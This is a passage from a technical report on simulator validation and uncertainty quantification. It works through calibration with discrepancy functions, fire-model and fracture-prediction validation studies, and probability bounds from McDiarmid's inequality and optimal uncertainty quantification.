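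In the drag example, suppose a laboratory measures drag only between 4 and 6 m/s. The simulator uses 5cv and the real drag is cv², so the discrepancy ranges from −4c to 6c. An analyst who assumes that discrepancies elsewhere are of similar size might set σ to 5c and ℓ to 2 m/s. At 50 m/s, the simulated drag is 250c and the 95 percent interval is about 240c to 260c, but the real drag is 2,500c.

The interval would contain the real drag only if σ were above about 1,100c. Analysts often estimate σ and ℓ from the data, but data from 4 to 6 m/s can show only how the discrepancy varies between those speeds. Using the same σ at 50 m/s assumes that the discrepancy is no larger there. The interval's 95 percent probability is therefore conditional on the prior. The guarantees in a later section don't need such a prior, but they restrict how testers choose the test conditions.

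### Defining the parameter as the best fit

One response is to define θ as the value that fits best over a chosen range of conditions, as *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) does. *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) builds such a definition into the Gaussian process.

Suppose that the best θ minimises ∫ δ(x)² over the chosen range. A small change in θ then has no first-order effect on the integral, which means that

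∫ δ(x) (∂f/∂θ) dx = 0

The discrepancy must be orthogonal to the simulator's gradient, which is x for the simple machine, so ∫ xδ(x) dx = 0. Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior includes many discrepancy functions that violate this condition and so contradict the definition of θ. Plumlee modifies the correlations so that every function drawn from the prior satisfies the condition.

The data can then determine θ, but the result may not be its physical value. Over efforts from 0.2 to 4, the best fit for the simple machine is 0.566. Plumlee does not claim to recover the physical value, and treats the parameter as depending on reality, the simulator and the chosen measure of fit. In one of Plumlee's examples, a simulator of a falling ball ignores air resistance. It matches the first second of the fall better with gravity set to 6 and a starting speed of 1.5 than with the true values of 10 and 1. The definition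 covers only the chosen range, so it adds no information about the discrepancy elsewhere.

### Putting the discrepancy inside the equations

Another response is to correct the simulator's equations instead of its output. Sargsyan, Najm and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Statistical Calibration of Physical Models*, give the parameters a probability distribution that represents the model's error, so that the simulator produces a spread of predictions. Morrison, Oliver and Moser (2018), in *Representing Model Inadequacy*, add a random correction that conserves atoms to the rate equations of a simplified combustion model.

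An embedded discrepancy of this kind has two advantages over one added to the output. It can obey physical laws that the modellers trust, such as conservation of mass, and it carries over to other outputs. For example, correcting the drag law changes the predictions of both how far a ball flies and how fast it hits a wall, whereas a correction added to the distance leaves the predicted speed unchanged.

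An embedded correction still needs information about the new conditions. Between 4 and 6 m/s, the linear law matches the real drag if k varies from 4c to 6c. An analyst who gives k that range gets a drag between 200c and 300c at 50 m/s. This interval is five times as wide as the one from the Gaussian process, because the effect of uncertainty in k grows with speed. The real drag of 2,500c is still far outside it, because the embedded correction wrongly keeps drag proportional to speed. A more flexible correction could include the quadratic law, but measurements between 4 and 6 m/s would not determine the drag it predicts at 50 m/s.

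### A successful extrapolation

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong report a successful extrapolation on industrial data. They studied the multilayer mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making advanced computer chips. Heating makes the layers diffuse into one another, which reduces the mirror's reflectance. The simulator has two unknown physical parameters, which describe how well a barrier layer blocks diffusion and how strongly diffusion depends on temperature.

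Their method separates the error due to a wrong parameter from the error that remains at the true value θ*. With a single parameter, they write the difference between reality and the simulator as

δ(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x)(θ − θ*) + r(x, θ)

Here α is the discrepancy at the true parameter value, the β term is the first-order effect of using a wrong value, and r contains the higher-order effects. Li and Xiong prove that this determines θ* uniquely under four conditions:

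- α has a preset average over a chosen region of conditions, zero by default.
- β does not average to zero over that region.
- r and its slope with respect to θ are both zero at θ*.
- r averages to zero over the region for every θ.

With several parameters, the method needs one region for each, and the averages of β must form an invertible matrix.

To prove uniqueness, suppose that two values θ₁ and θ₂ both satisfied the conditions for the same δ. Set θ = θ₁ in both versions of the equation and average over the region. The averages of α cancel and r drops out, which leaves (θ₁ − θ₂) times the average of β equal to zero. Since the average of β is not zero, θ₁ and θ₂ must be equal.

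A unique answer can still be wrong, as the 2022 paper by Li and Xiong, which introduced the version without r, shows on the simple machine. If the analyst assumes that α averages zero over efforts from 0.2 to 4, the unique answer is 0.574. If the analyst assumes this only over efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction matters less, the answer is 0.628. To get the correct value of 0.65 from the full range, the analyst has to preset the integral of α to −0.6035, which is the simulator's total error over the range and is what the analyst was trying to find.

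The condition on the average of r also requires the simulator's average output over the region to be a straight-line function of θ, because reality does not depend on which θ the analyst tries. The mirror simulator's output is an exponential of an exponential, and its average over the lower-temperature region is a curved function of θ, so the theorem applies to the mirrors only approximately.

For the test, Li and Xiong used 100 measurements of mirrors heated to between 250 and 500 degrees for various times. They fitted each method to the measurements at 400 degrees or below and used it to predict the rest. The simulator gives an undamaged mirror a reflectance of 0.68.

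| Method | Root-mean-square error in reflectance | Measurements inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Xiong, with r | 0.011 | 100% |
| Li and Xiong, without r | 0.028 | 100% |
| Plumlee's orthogonal prior | 0.023 | 60% |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Bayesian projected calibration | 0.113 | 0% |

The new method had less than half the error of any other. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method was less accurate, but its intervals were wide enough. Bayesian projected calibration, which also defines the parameter as the best fit, gave a narrow posterior for its parameters even though none of its intervals contained the measurement.

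Li and Xiong attribute their success to recovering the physical parameters more accurately. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the mirrors' true parameters. The evidence also comes from a single data set, which they modified for confidentiality.

Their synthetic tests, where the true parameter is known, support the method less than they seem to. In one test, the estimates stay close to the true value of 2, with a typical error of 0.013, even when the preset average of α is wrong. But with the wrong average of zero, the value that satisfies the theorem's conditions is about 1.82, so something other than the theorem must be keeping the estimates near 2. One possible reason is that the simulator in this test contains a term symmetric about θ = 2, which there is no reason to expect in a real simulator.

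The theorem also assumes that δ is known over the whole range of conditions. If two versions of α agree up to 400 degrees and differ above that, they fit the same measurements, and both satisfy the theorem's conditions if the chosen regions end at 400 degrees. The method extrapolates by running the simulator with the recovered parameters and letting the estimate of α shrink toward zero. This works if the simulator with correct parameters is nearly right at high temperatures, which seems to be the case for these mirrors up to 500 degrees. It would fail for the simple machine, where the discrepancy at the true parameter value keeps growing.

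Li and Xiong list several effects that the mirror simulator omits, including abrupt structural changes as stress in the layers is released. If such a change began at 550 degrees, neither the fitted data nor the test data would show it.

### Internal and external discrepancy

Statisticians sometimes divide the discrepancy into an internal part, which they can investigate by experimenting on the simulator, and an external part, which they cannot. To estimate the internal part, they vary what the simulator normally holds fixed, such as the starting conditions, the weather, or a coefficient that is constant in the program but not in reality. The spread in the output shows how much those simplifications could matter. This method needs no new measurements of the system, and they can repeat it under any conditions the simulator accepts.

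The ball simulator, for example, keeps k constant throughout a flight, although the density of air varies. It predicts that the ball travels 900 metres while slowing from 50 to 5 m/s. Varying k by up to 20 percent in either direction gives distances from 750 to 1,125 metres. The real distance is 230 metres, which is well outside the range that an analyst could report as the internal discrepancy.

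The rest of the error is external. Every run uses the linear drag law, so no number of runs can show that the law is wrong. Analysts have to estimate the external part from expert judgement or from measurements. Measurements between 4 and 6 m/s would not be enough, so analysts who rely on measurements would have to extend the validation domain by measuring drag at much higher speeds.

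## What does an experimental validation campaign establish?

A validation campaign is a planned series of experiments to find out how wrong a simulator is. The statistical methods in the previous section can use existing measurements, whereas in a campaign the experimenters choose which conditions to test and how precisely to measure. They get an estimate of the simulator's error, with an uncertainty, for the conditions they test. To apply that estimate to any other condition, they need to argue that the condition resembles the tested ones.

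### The steps of a campaign

Engineers start with the quantity of interest, such as the temperature that an electrical cable reaches in a fire, and ask how accurately they need to know it. *Model Validation under Uncertainty*, the guide to the VIMSEO model-validation software, warns against fixing an accuracy target before considering the cost of the experiments. An experiment can confirm that a simulator is within 2 percent of reality only if the experiment's own uncertainty is below 2 percent, and that may be too expensive.

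They then plan experiments at several levels of complexity. The simplest experiments each isolate one effect, for example by heating a single cable. More complex ones combine several effects, and the most complex test the full system or the closest thing to it that they can afford. Testing only the full system would be risky because errors can cancel. A fire simulator that overestimates both the heat released and the heat lost through the walls may predict the right temperature for one room but the wrong temperature for a room with thicker walls.

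During each experiment, the team measures the inputs as well as the output. If a burner releases 10 percent more heat than planned and the modellers simulate the planned fire, they will mistake the effect of the wrong heat input for an error in the simulator.

The modellers should also commit to a prediction before they see the measurement it will be compared with. A simulation involves many choices, such as the mesh, the material law and how the object's edges are held, and modellers who know the result can keep adjusting these choices until the output matches.

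### The error in a single test

ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, publishes a standard called V&V 20 that gives the usual calculation for a single test. If the simulator's result is S and the measured value is D, the comparison error is

E = S − D

Both numbers differ from the unknown true value. S differs from it by the model error, the numerical error and the error caused by wrong inputs, and D differs from it by the measurement error. Subtracting removes the true value and leaves

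model error = E − (numerical error + input error − measurement error)

Nobody knows the three errors in brackets, but engineers can estimate a standard uncertainty for each, which is the typical size of the error. If the errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Suppose the simulation gives 105, the experiment gives 100, and the numerical, input and measurement uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2. Then E is 5, u_val is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and the model error is 5 ± 3. The 3 is one standard uncertainty, so the 95 percent range is roughly −1 to 11. The test is therefore compatible with zero model error and with an error more than twice the observed difference.

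If the measurement uncertainty were 10 instead of 2, the result would be 5 ± 10. An imprecise experiment can't show that a simulator is accurate, and reporting E without u_val hides the imprecision.

### Comparing whole distributions

Repeated experiments give different results, because no two fires or steel bars are quite alike. Engineers may therefore want to compare the predicted distribution of results with the measured one. Ferson and Oberkampf's area metric does this with cumulative distributions. Let F(y) be the fraction of simulated results that are at most y, and G(y) the fraction of measured results that are at most y. The metric is the area between the two curves:

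d = ∫ |F(y) − G(y)| dy

The area has the same units as the quantity being compared. When there are as many simulated results as measured ones, it equals the average absolute difference between the two lists after each is sorted and their values are paired in order. With measured values of 90 and 110 and simulated values of 95 and 115, both differences are 5, so the area is 5.

The area is also 5 if the simulated values are 95 and 105, which underestimate the spread, or 85 and 115, which overestimate it. If a part breaks above 108, the simulator that gives 95 and 105 would predict no failures, although half of the real parts fail. VIMSEO criticises the metric for this reason and recommends keeping the simulated and measured results side by side.

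The metric also stays above zero for a perfect simulator when there are few measurements. If the predicted distribution is normal and exactly right, and the only measurement falls at its centre, the area is still 0.8 standard deviations.

### Fire models for nuclear power plants

Engineers at American nuclear power plants use simulators to predict whether a fire would damage cables and other equipment. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification and Validation of Selected Fire Models for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2016), a joint study with the Electric Power Research Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared five of these simulators with full-scale fire experiments. The first version of the study, in 2007, used 26 experiments. The 2016 version used 340 according to its preface, or almost 500 according to its conclusion, in spaces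 ranging from a room 2.1 metres high to an aircraft hangar 22 metres high.

Two of the tools are collections of simple formulas. Two others, CFAST and MAGIC, are zone models, which divide each room into a hot upper layer and a cooler lower layer and treat each as roughly uniform. The fifth, the Fire Dynamics Simulator (FDS), divides the room into many small cells and calculates the flow of gas and heat between them.

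The study summarises each tool's accuracy with two numbers per quantity, using a method that McGrattan and Toman (2011), in *Quantifying Model Error*, developed. The bias factor shows how far the tool is off on average, so a factor of 1.25 means that it predicts values 25 percent too high. The scatter is the relative standard deviation around that average. To calculate it, the analyst takes the logarithm of each ratio of prediction to measurement, finds the variance of these logarithms, and subtracts the variance that comes from the experiments:

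scatter² = variance of ln(prediction / measurement) − (experimental uncertainty)²

The experimental uncertainty includes errors in the inputs as well as in the measured output. For the temperature of the hot layer, for example, the thermocouples have an uncertainty of about 5 percent. The heat release of the fire has an uncertainty of about 7.5 percent, which changes the temperature rise by about 5 percent because the rise grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the heat release. Combining the two 5 percent uncertainties by root sum of squares gives a total of about 7 percent.

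| Quantity | CFAST bias | CFAST scatter | FDS bias | FDS scatter | Experimental uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise of the hot layer, natural ventilation | 1.21 | 38% | 1.02 | 7% | 7% |
| Temperature rise of a target, such as a cable or beam | 1.25 | 49% | 0.99 | 17% | 7% |
| Heat flux to a target | 1.04 | 59% | 0.97 | 26% | 11% |
| Smoke concentration | 3.42 | 68% | 2.63 | 60% | 19% |

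FDS predicts the temperature of the hot layer about as accurately as experimenters can determine it, but it predicts more than two and a half times the measured amount of smoke. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that the models ignore smoke that sticks to walls and ceilings. A comparison between models would mostly miss this error, because CFAST's average overprediction is only about 1.3 times that of FDS. An analyst who took FDS as the truth would find a much smaller error in CFAST than the experiments show.

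A bias factor near 1 can also be misleading. CFAST's factor for heat flux is 1.04, but zone models average the temperature over a whole layer, so they tend to predict too little heat for objects near the fire and too much for objects far from it. These errors largely cancel in the bias factor and show up as scatter instead. CFAST is therefore likely to underpredict the heat flux to a cable next to the fire, making the cable seem safer than it is.

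The study shows how to turn the bias factor and relative standard deviation into a probability. Suppose a cable fails at 330°C, the room starts at 20°C, and FDS predicts a peak cable temperature of 300°C, a rise of 280 degrees. Dividing by the bias factor of 0.99 gives a corrected rise of 283 degrees, and 17 percent of that is a standard deviation of 48 degrees. Failure requires a rise of 310 degrees, which is 27 degrees, or 0.56 standard deviations, above the corrected prediction. The study gives the probability of failure as 0.40, but its formula gives 0.29.

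That probability assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the new fire resembles the mixture of fires in the experiments. The first assumption fails in one comparison in the study, because the errors from a single series of experiments are skewed relative to the rest. The second is a matter of judgement, because the researchers used the experiments that were available rather than a random sample of the fires that could happen in a power plant. The guarantees in the next section require such a random sample.

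The results also depend on what inputs the modellers received. FDS is more accurate when the user specifies how much heat the fire releases than when the simulator predicts it. Weinschenk's *Using Fire Dynamics Simulator* reports a comparison in which FDS predicted how fast fires spread through grass, pine needles and similar fuels. The bias factor was 0.99, but the scatter was 50 percent, so a 95 percent range for a single fire extends from about zero to twice the predicted speed.

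### Blind predictions of fracture

The fire experiments were already on record when the modellers ran their simulations. In a blind challenge, the organisers withhold the results until every team has submitted its predictions. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, has organised several such challenges on metal fracture. In the first, according to Sandia's *Engineering success by predicting failure*, none of the 13 predictions matched all the experimental results.

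*The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) describes a later round with 21 teams. Sandia tested a small 3D-printed stainless steel bar with several holes and an internal cavity. The teams received X-ray scans of the bars and measurements from simpler bars, some notched, printed in the same batch. They had to predict the force on the bar as it stretched, and could also give 20th and 80th percentiles to show how much the force would vary between bars of the same design. Sandia pulled 19 bars until they broke.

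Readers can count from the published predictions how many teams came close and how many gave a range that contained the average measured force. Ten teams gave both ends of a range.

| Stretch | Average measured force | Central prediction within 10% | Own 20–80% range contains the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 7.88 kN | 19 of 21 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.50 mm | 8.16 kN | 17 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.75 mm | 8.20 kN | 11 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
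| 1.00 mm | 6.54 kN | 1 of 20 | 3 of 10 |

A range that correctly described the middle 60 percent of bars would normally contain the average bar. Only 10 of the 40 ranges did. The three that contained it at 1 mm were about five times as wide as the real spread between bars. Another team gave a range 0.017 kN wide and missed the average by 1.2 kN. The teams' ranges mostly reflected variation in the material and the shape of the bar, and few teams allowed for the possibility that their model of fracture was wrong.

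Two of the 21 central predictions of peak force fell between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the measurements, with eight above and eleven below. But the measured range was very narrow, and most teams were within 5 percent of the average. Kramer and colleagues also credit two teams with staying within the experimental bounds at all four stretches. At 1 mm those teams predicted 7.43 and 7.24 kN, both above the measured 80th percentile of 6.96 kN, so the claim can be true only if the bounds are the full range of test results.

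Every team correctly predicted where the bar would start to break. The forces at small stretches depend mainly on how the steel deforms, which the tests on simpler bars measured directly. At 1 mm they depend on how damage grows around the holes, which the teams modelled in very different ways. Some assumed that the metal fails at a fixed strain, while others modelled the growth of microscopic voids. Although most teams calibrated their models to the same two kinds of test, their predictions at 1 mm ranged from about 0 to 9 kN. The calibration data evidently did not determine which damage law was right. The 21 predictions are not fully independent, because seven came from a single university class.

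The most recent Sandia round was smaller, with five teams from within the laboratory predicting how a punch would pierce an aluminium structure. Kramer reports in *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* that all of them underestimated the extent of the damage. Their predictions of the speed needed to pierce the structure varied widely but were of the right order of magnitude.

Other fields run similar exercises. NASA's *Drag Prediction Workshop Grids* lists eight workshops on predicting aircraft drag between 2001 and 2026. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) scheduled the eighth for June 2026, and that workshop's organisers set up a working group on the source of the scatter between participants' results.

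### Using the simulator outside the tested range

ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) recommends validation data that reflect the intended use. A model of rush-hour traffic, for example, needs rush-hour data. But engineers often want a simulator because they can't test the conditions that matter, such as a severe accident. In those cases, the application domain extends beyond the validation domain.

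VIMSEO states that the error beyond the validation points cannot be bounded, which is true if the measurements are the only information. Any bound there needs an assumption about how the error changes, as with the discrepancy functions in the previous section.

One option is to fit a trend to the measured errors and extend it. In the drag example from the first section, the discrepancy measured between 4 and 6 m/s rises by about 5c for each additional metre per second. Extending a straight line through these measurements gives a discrepancy of about 225c at 50 m/s, but the true value is 2,250c. A quadratic trend would give the right answer. However, the two trends differ by less than 5 percent of the drag within the tested range, so the laboratory would need precise measurements to tell them apart. It would also have to assume that the better-fitting trend still holds at ten times the speed.

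Engineers can also leave a safety margin. The American nuclear weapons laboratories, which no longer explode weapons to test them, divide the margin between a predicted value and the point of failure by the uncertainty in the prediction. For the cable in the fire, that ratio is only 0.56. A larger ratio is reassuring if the uncertainty applies to the conditions in question. If the uncertainty was estimated from milder tests, the ratio can be high because those tests didn't reveal the larger errors.

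The safest response is not to use the simulator outside the tested range until that range has been extended. In an example from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, fire models had been validated in 2007 only for flames between 0.2 and 1.0 times the ceiling height. A 2012 guide therefore advised against using them for a fire with flames 1.6 times the ceiling height. The 2016 study added experiments with ratios up to 1.6 and withdrew that advice.

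The extension is weaker than it appears because only one series of experiments, in a room 2.4 metres high, had ratios above 1.2. The errors in that series were also skewed relative to the others in the comparison mentioned earlier. An engineer who applies the overall bias and scatter to a fire with a ratio of 1.6 is relying mostly on tests of smaller flames.

### Why testing every combination is impossible

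A campaign could avoid extrapolation by covering the whole application domain, but the number of tests grows too fast with the number of inputs. Ten inputs with five levels each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. At one test a day, running them all would take almost 27,000 years.

Even a campaign that tests a wide range of each input can miss most combinations of inputs. Suppose that a simulator has 20 inputs and a campaign covers 90 percent of the range of each. The tested region then contains only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of all possible combinations, because a combination is outside the region if any one of its inputs is, and on average two of the 20 are. Testers can instead draw conditions at random or concentrate on those that an optimizer selects, and later sections examine both approaches.

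This arithmetic treats all inputs as equally important, but they usually aren't. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that a complex fire model may need dozens of inputs, of which only a few noticeably change the results. For example, the fire's heat release strongly affects the temperature of a cable, while the thermal conductivity of the walls has little effect. But engineers usually identify the important inputs by varying them in a model, and this method can't reveal the importance of an effect that the model leaves out.

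### When dimensionless groups reduce the number of tests

Physics can reduce the number of inputs further. The drag on a smooth ball depends on its speed v, its diameter d, and the density ρ and viscosity μ of the air. Physical laws don't depend on the choice of units, so these four inputs can affect the drag only through a relationship of the form

drag / (ρv²d²) = function of (ρvd/μ)

The quantity in brackets on the right is the Reynolds number, a dimensionless group (a combination of inputs whose units cancel). Five tests at different Reynolds numbers might be enough, instead of the 5⁴ = 625 tests needed to cover every combination of five levels of each input.

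This also allows a test under one set of conditions to stand in for a test under another. The laboratory can test only between 4 and 6 m/s, but it could find the drag on the original ball at 50 m/s by testing a ball ten times as wide at 5 m/s. Speed times diameter would be the same in both cases, so the Reynolds number would be the same, and so would the drag. The laboratory would measure 2,500c, which would show that the simulator's prediction of 250c is too low by a factor of ten.

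The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also describes each fire experiment with dimensionless groups. It uses six, including the ratio of flame height to ceiling height, the shape of the room, and a Froude number that compares the speed of the rising gases with the speed buoyancy alone would cause. A user calculates these groups for a new fire and checks whether they lie within the tested ranges.

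Testing every combination of six groups at five levels would still require 15,625 tests, and the study's table gives a range for each group separately. The Froude number goes up to 9.1 and the ratio of room length to height up to 8.3, so a fire with a Froude number of 8 in a room with a ratio of 8 would pass the check, even though no experiment came close to that combination. The experiments with Froude numbers above 6.1 took place in a space with a ratio of 4.9, and those with a ratio above 7.1 had Froude numbers of at most 0.3.

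Sometimes a small-scale test can't match all the dimensionless groups. The waves a ship makes depend on its speed divided by the square root of its length, so a 1/25-scale model has to move at a fifth of the ship's speed to reproduce them. In the same water, its Reynolds number is then 125 times too small, so the friction along its hull doesn't scale correctly to the full-size ship. Engineers have to correct the friction using a mathematical model, which has its own error.

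A system described by a few dimensionless groups may still not behave smoothly. The drag coefficient of a smooth ball falls by more than half over a narrow range of Reynolds numbers near 300,000, where the flow near its surface becomes turbulent. Five widely spaced tests could miss the drop. Other systems can't be described by a short list of groups. The strength of a 3D-printed bar depends on where its voids are and how rough its surface is, and a machine under software control can change its behaviour abruptly when a reading crosses a threshold.

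The list of groups also comes from the same understanding of physics as the simulator. Suppose that modellers correct the drag law to cv² and want to test it for a ball at 500 m/s, but overlook that air compresses at such speeds. Their list contains only the Reynolds number, so they match it by testing a ball a hundred times as wide at 5 m/s. The simulator's prediction matches the result. But the original ball moves at about one and a half times the speed of sound, and experiences much more drag than the simulator or the test indicates.

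## How can a limited number of tests give a probability bound?

In a validation campaign, engineers measure the simulator's error under conditions they choose. If they instead draw the conditions at random from a test distribution, such as the mix of loads, speeds and weather that a car encounters in use, they can also bound the probability of a failure or a large error under untested conditions, though the bound holds only for that distribution.

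### Testing without a simulator

Suppose a car must brake automatically before it reaches a barrier. Engineers test it N times under randomly drawn conditions, and it always stops in time. If its true failure probability were ε or more, the chance of N passes in a row would be at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.01 and N = 459, this is just below 0.01, so the engineers can say with 99 percent confidence that the car fails less than 1 percent of the time. The confidence refers to the random draw of the tests. A car that fails 1 percent of the time or more would pass all 459 tests in at most 1 in 100 such campaigns.

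In *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities*, Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz (2008) give 23,025 as the number of tests needed for the same result. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability. The calculation above requires far fewer tests. It also works without the true failure probability, although they argue that not knowing this probability forces testers to use Hoeffding's inequality.

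| Failure probability to rule out | Confidence | Tests needed | Number according to Lucas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 | 115 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 | 23,025 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 6,905 | 3,453,877 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 13.8 million | 6.9 trillion |

Both columns assume that no test ends in failure. Even the smaller numbers of tests become impractical when failures must be very rare, so Lucas and colleagues use a simulator so that fewer real tests are needed.

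### McDiarmid's inequality

Their method relies on the fact that an output with many independent inputs, none of them dominant, rarely strays far from its mean. Let G be the real system's output, such as the distance left between the car and the barrier. Let Dᵢ be the largest change in G that results from changing input i alone, with the other inputs fixed at any values within their ranges. The diameter of G is

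D_G = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²)

If the inputs are independent, McDiarmid's inequality states that, for any positive r,

P(G ≤ mean of G − r) ≤ exp(−2r²/D_G²)

The proof reveals the inputs one at a time. Revealing input i shifts the expected output by an amount that has mean zero and varies over a range no wider than Dᵢ. For any positive λ, Hoeffding's lemma then limits the mean of exp(λ × shift) to exp(λ²Dᵢ²/8). Multiplying these limits for all inputs gives exp(λ²D_G²/8). By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches t with probability at most its mean divided by t. The output therefore falls r or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−λr + λ²D_G²/8). This bound is smallest at λ = 4r/D_G², where the exponent is −2r²/D_G².

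If the system fails when G is at or below a threshold, the margin M is the mean of G minus that threshold. The failure probability is then at most exp(−2M²/D_G²).

Measuring D_G directly would take a great many real tests. Let F be the simulator's output for the same inputs. Since G = F + (G − F), the triangle inequality gives D_G ≤ D_F + D_{G−F}. Engineers can find the model diameter D_F by running the simulator. The error diameter D_{G−F} describes how much the simulator's error varies. An error that is the same under all conditions changes the margin but adds nothing to the diameter. In the form that McKerns, Strand and colleagues (2012) give in *Building a Framework for Predictive Science*, the bound becomes

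failure probability ≤ exp(−2M²/(D_F + D_{G−F})²)

Lucas and colleagues originally used separate bounds for the probability of a simulated failure and the probability of a large simulator error. Adding the two doubles their bound.

Suppose the car stops 2.5 metres short of the barrier on average, so M is 2.5. The car has 25 independent inputs, such as the load, the tyre pressures and the brake temperatures. Each input can change the remaining distance in the simulator by at most 0.2 metres, which gives a model diameter of √25 × 0.2 = 1. Each can change the simulator's error by at most 0.04 metres, so the error diameter is 0.2. The failure probability is then at most exp(−2 × 2.5²/1.2²) = 0.00017, or about 1 in 5,900.

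Suppose the simulator is much less accurate in one corner of the input ranges, such as a heavy load on worn tyres, and nobody tested there. If this corner raises the error diameter to 1.0, the bound becomes exp(−2 × 2.5²/2²) = 0.044, about 260 times as high. The diameter is a worst case over the input ranges, so the bound rises by this much however rarely the car encounters this corner.

### What the engineers have to supply

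McDiarmid's inequality is a theorem, but engineers have to supply the diameters, the mean and the independence of the inputs.

Lucas and colleagues find diameters with an optimizer that searches for the largest change in the output. Finding the model diameter requires only computation, but each step of the search for the error diameter requires a real test and a simulator run under the same conditions. Engineers also have to repeat tests at the same settings to find the effect of inputs that the simulator leaves out. Lucas and colleagues expect the error of a good simulator to vary so little that a few tests will be enough.

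However, a search only finds the largest change among the conditions tested. Engineers can't test every combination of 25 inputs, so they could easily miss the heavy load on worn tyres. The search would then return 0.2 instead of 1.0, and the engineers would report a bound of 0.00017 that they had not established. To rule this out, they have to assume something about the error between the tested conditions.

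The mean depends on how often each condition occurs, so engineers have to estimate it from random draws. They can compute the simulator's mean output and need real tests only to estimate the mean error. Scovel and Steinwart (2013), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, turn the method into a statistical test and give a formula for the allowance. For 20 random tests, an error diameter of 0.2 and 99 percent confidence, the allowance is 0.2 × √(ln 100/40), or 0.07 metres. This reduces the margin from 2.50 to 2.43 and raises the bound to 0.00027. Establishing the same bound without a simulator would take about 17,000 tests with no failures. Most of this reduction in testing depends on the error diameter, which 20 random tests can't establish.

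Independence matters just as much. Suppose each of the 25 inputs moves the remaining distance up or down by 0.12 metres. If they all moved together, the car would stop either 5.5 metres before the barrier or 0.5 metres past it and would fail half of the time, even though the diameters and the mean would be the same as before. An optimizer that picks the inputs also breaks the assumption, because it does not draw them at random.

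If all these conditions hold, the bound covers one future stop under randomly drawn conditions. It is valid for every input distribution with independent inputs, the stated ranges and the stated mean output.

*On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems* (Wallstrom, 2013) shows that the method is useful only when many inputs matter about equally. An output can't differ from its mean by more than its range, which is at most D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ. If the car had only four inputs and the same diameter of 1.2, the range would be at most 2.4 metres. That is less than the margin, so failure would be impossible, but McDiarmid's inequality would still give a bound of 0.00017 on the probability of failure.

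Wallstrom defines an effective number of inputs, (ΣDᵢ)²/ΣDᵢ², which is low when a few inputs dominate. For a failure probability of 0.005 and a mean in the middle of the range, this number must exceed 10.6 before McDiarmid's inequality can give a better bound than the range. In Wallstrom's computational examples, it was often only three or four.

### The best bound that the information allows

In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010), Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues look for the tightest bound that a given set of assumptions supports. The analyst lists everything known about the system, such as the ranges of its inputs and its mean output. A scenario is any combination of a response function and an input distribution that is consistent with the list. The analyst then computes the highest and lowest failure probabilities among all scenarios.

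If the highest failure probability is within the tolerance, the system is safe in every scenario and the analyst can certify it. If the lowest is above the tolerance, the system is unsafe in every scenario. Otherwise the analyst cannot decide, because the system is safe in some scenarios and unsafe in others.

For example, suppose an output always lies between 0 and 1, has a mean of 0.1, and causes a failure at 0.5 or above. Failures are most frequent if the output is exactly 0.5 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, so the highest possible failure probability is 0.2. The lowest is zero, because the output could always be 0.1. An analyst who tolerates a failure probability of up to 0.3 can certify this system, but one who tolerates only 0.01 cannot decide. If the mean were 0.6 instead, the output would have to reach 0.5 at least a fifth of the time, so the failure probability would certainly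 exceed 0.01.

The worst case in this example has only two possible outputs. Owhadi and colleagues prove a similar result for complicated systems when the information consists of limits on averages. It is then enough to consider distributions that give each input only a few possible values, so a computer can search over those values and their probabilities.

In one example of the method, a steel ball 1.8 mm wide hits a steel plate at 2.1 to 2.8 kilometres per second. The plate's thickness and angle also vary. Failure means that the ball does not make a hole. The analyst knows that the three inputs are independent and that the mean area of the hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². Changing the thickness, angle or speed alone can change the area by up to 8.86, 4.17 or 7.20 mm² respectively.

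| Method | Information about the response | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid's inequality | Largest change from each input | 66.4% |
| Optimal bound | Largest change from each input | 43.7% |
| Optimal bound | Complete formula for the hole's area | 37.9% |

The last scenario shows where the system is weak. All balls arrive head-on at 2.289 kilometres per second, which is just too slow to pierce the thickest plate, and 37.9 percent of the plates have that thickness. Better control of the angle would not lower this bound, but better control of the thickness might.

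None of these bounds would certify the ball for any demanding use. The analyst can't reject it either, because the ball might always hit under conditions that produce a 6 mm² hole, which would satisfy every assumption without any failures. The result is therefore "cannot decide" for any tolerance below 37.9 percent.

Owhadi and colleagues found the 37.9 percent by numerical search, and they distinguish it from their theorems. If the search missed a worse scenario, the true maximum would be higher. The example uses a formula that they fitted to 56 experimental shots in place of reality, so it does not test whether the formula's own errors matter. *Rigorous model-based uncertainty quantification with application to terminal ballistics* (2011) applies a version of the concentration method to real shots at aluminium plates, in which the speed varied randomly and the size of the hole varied considerably.

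### Using measurements that already exist

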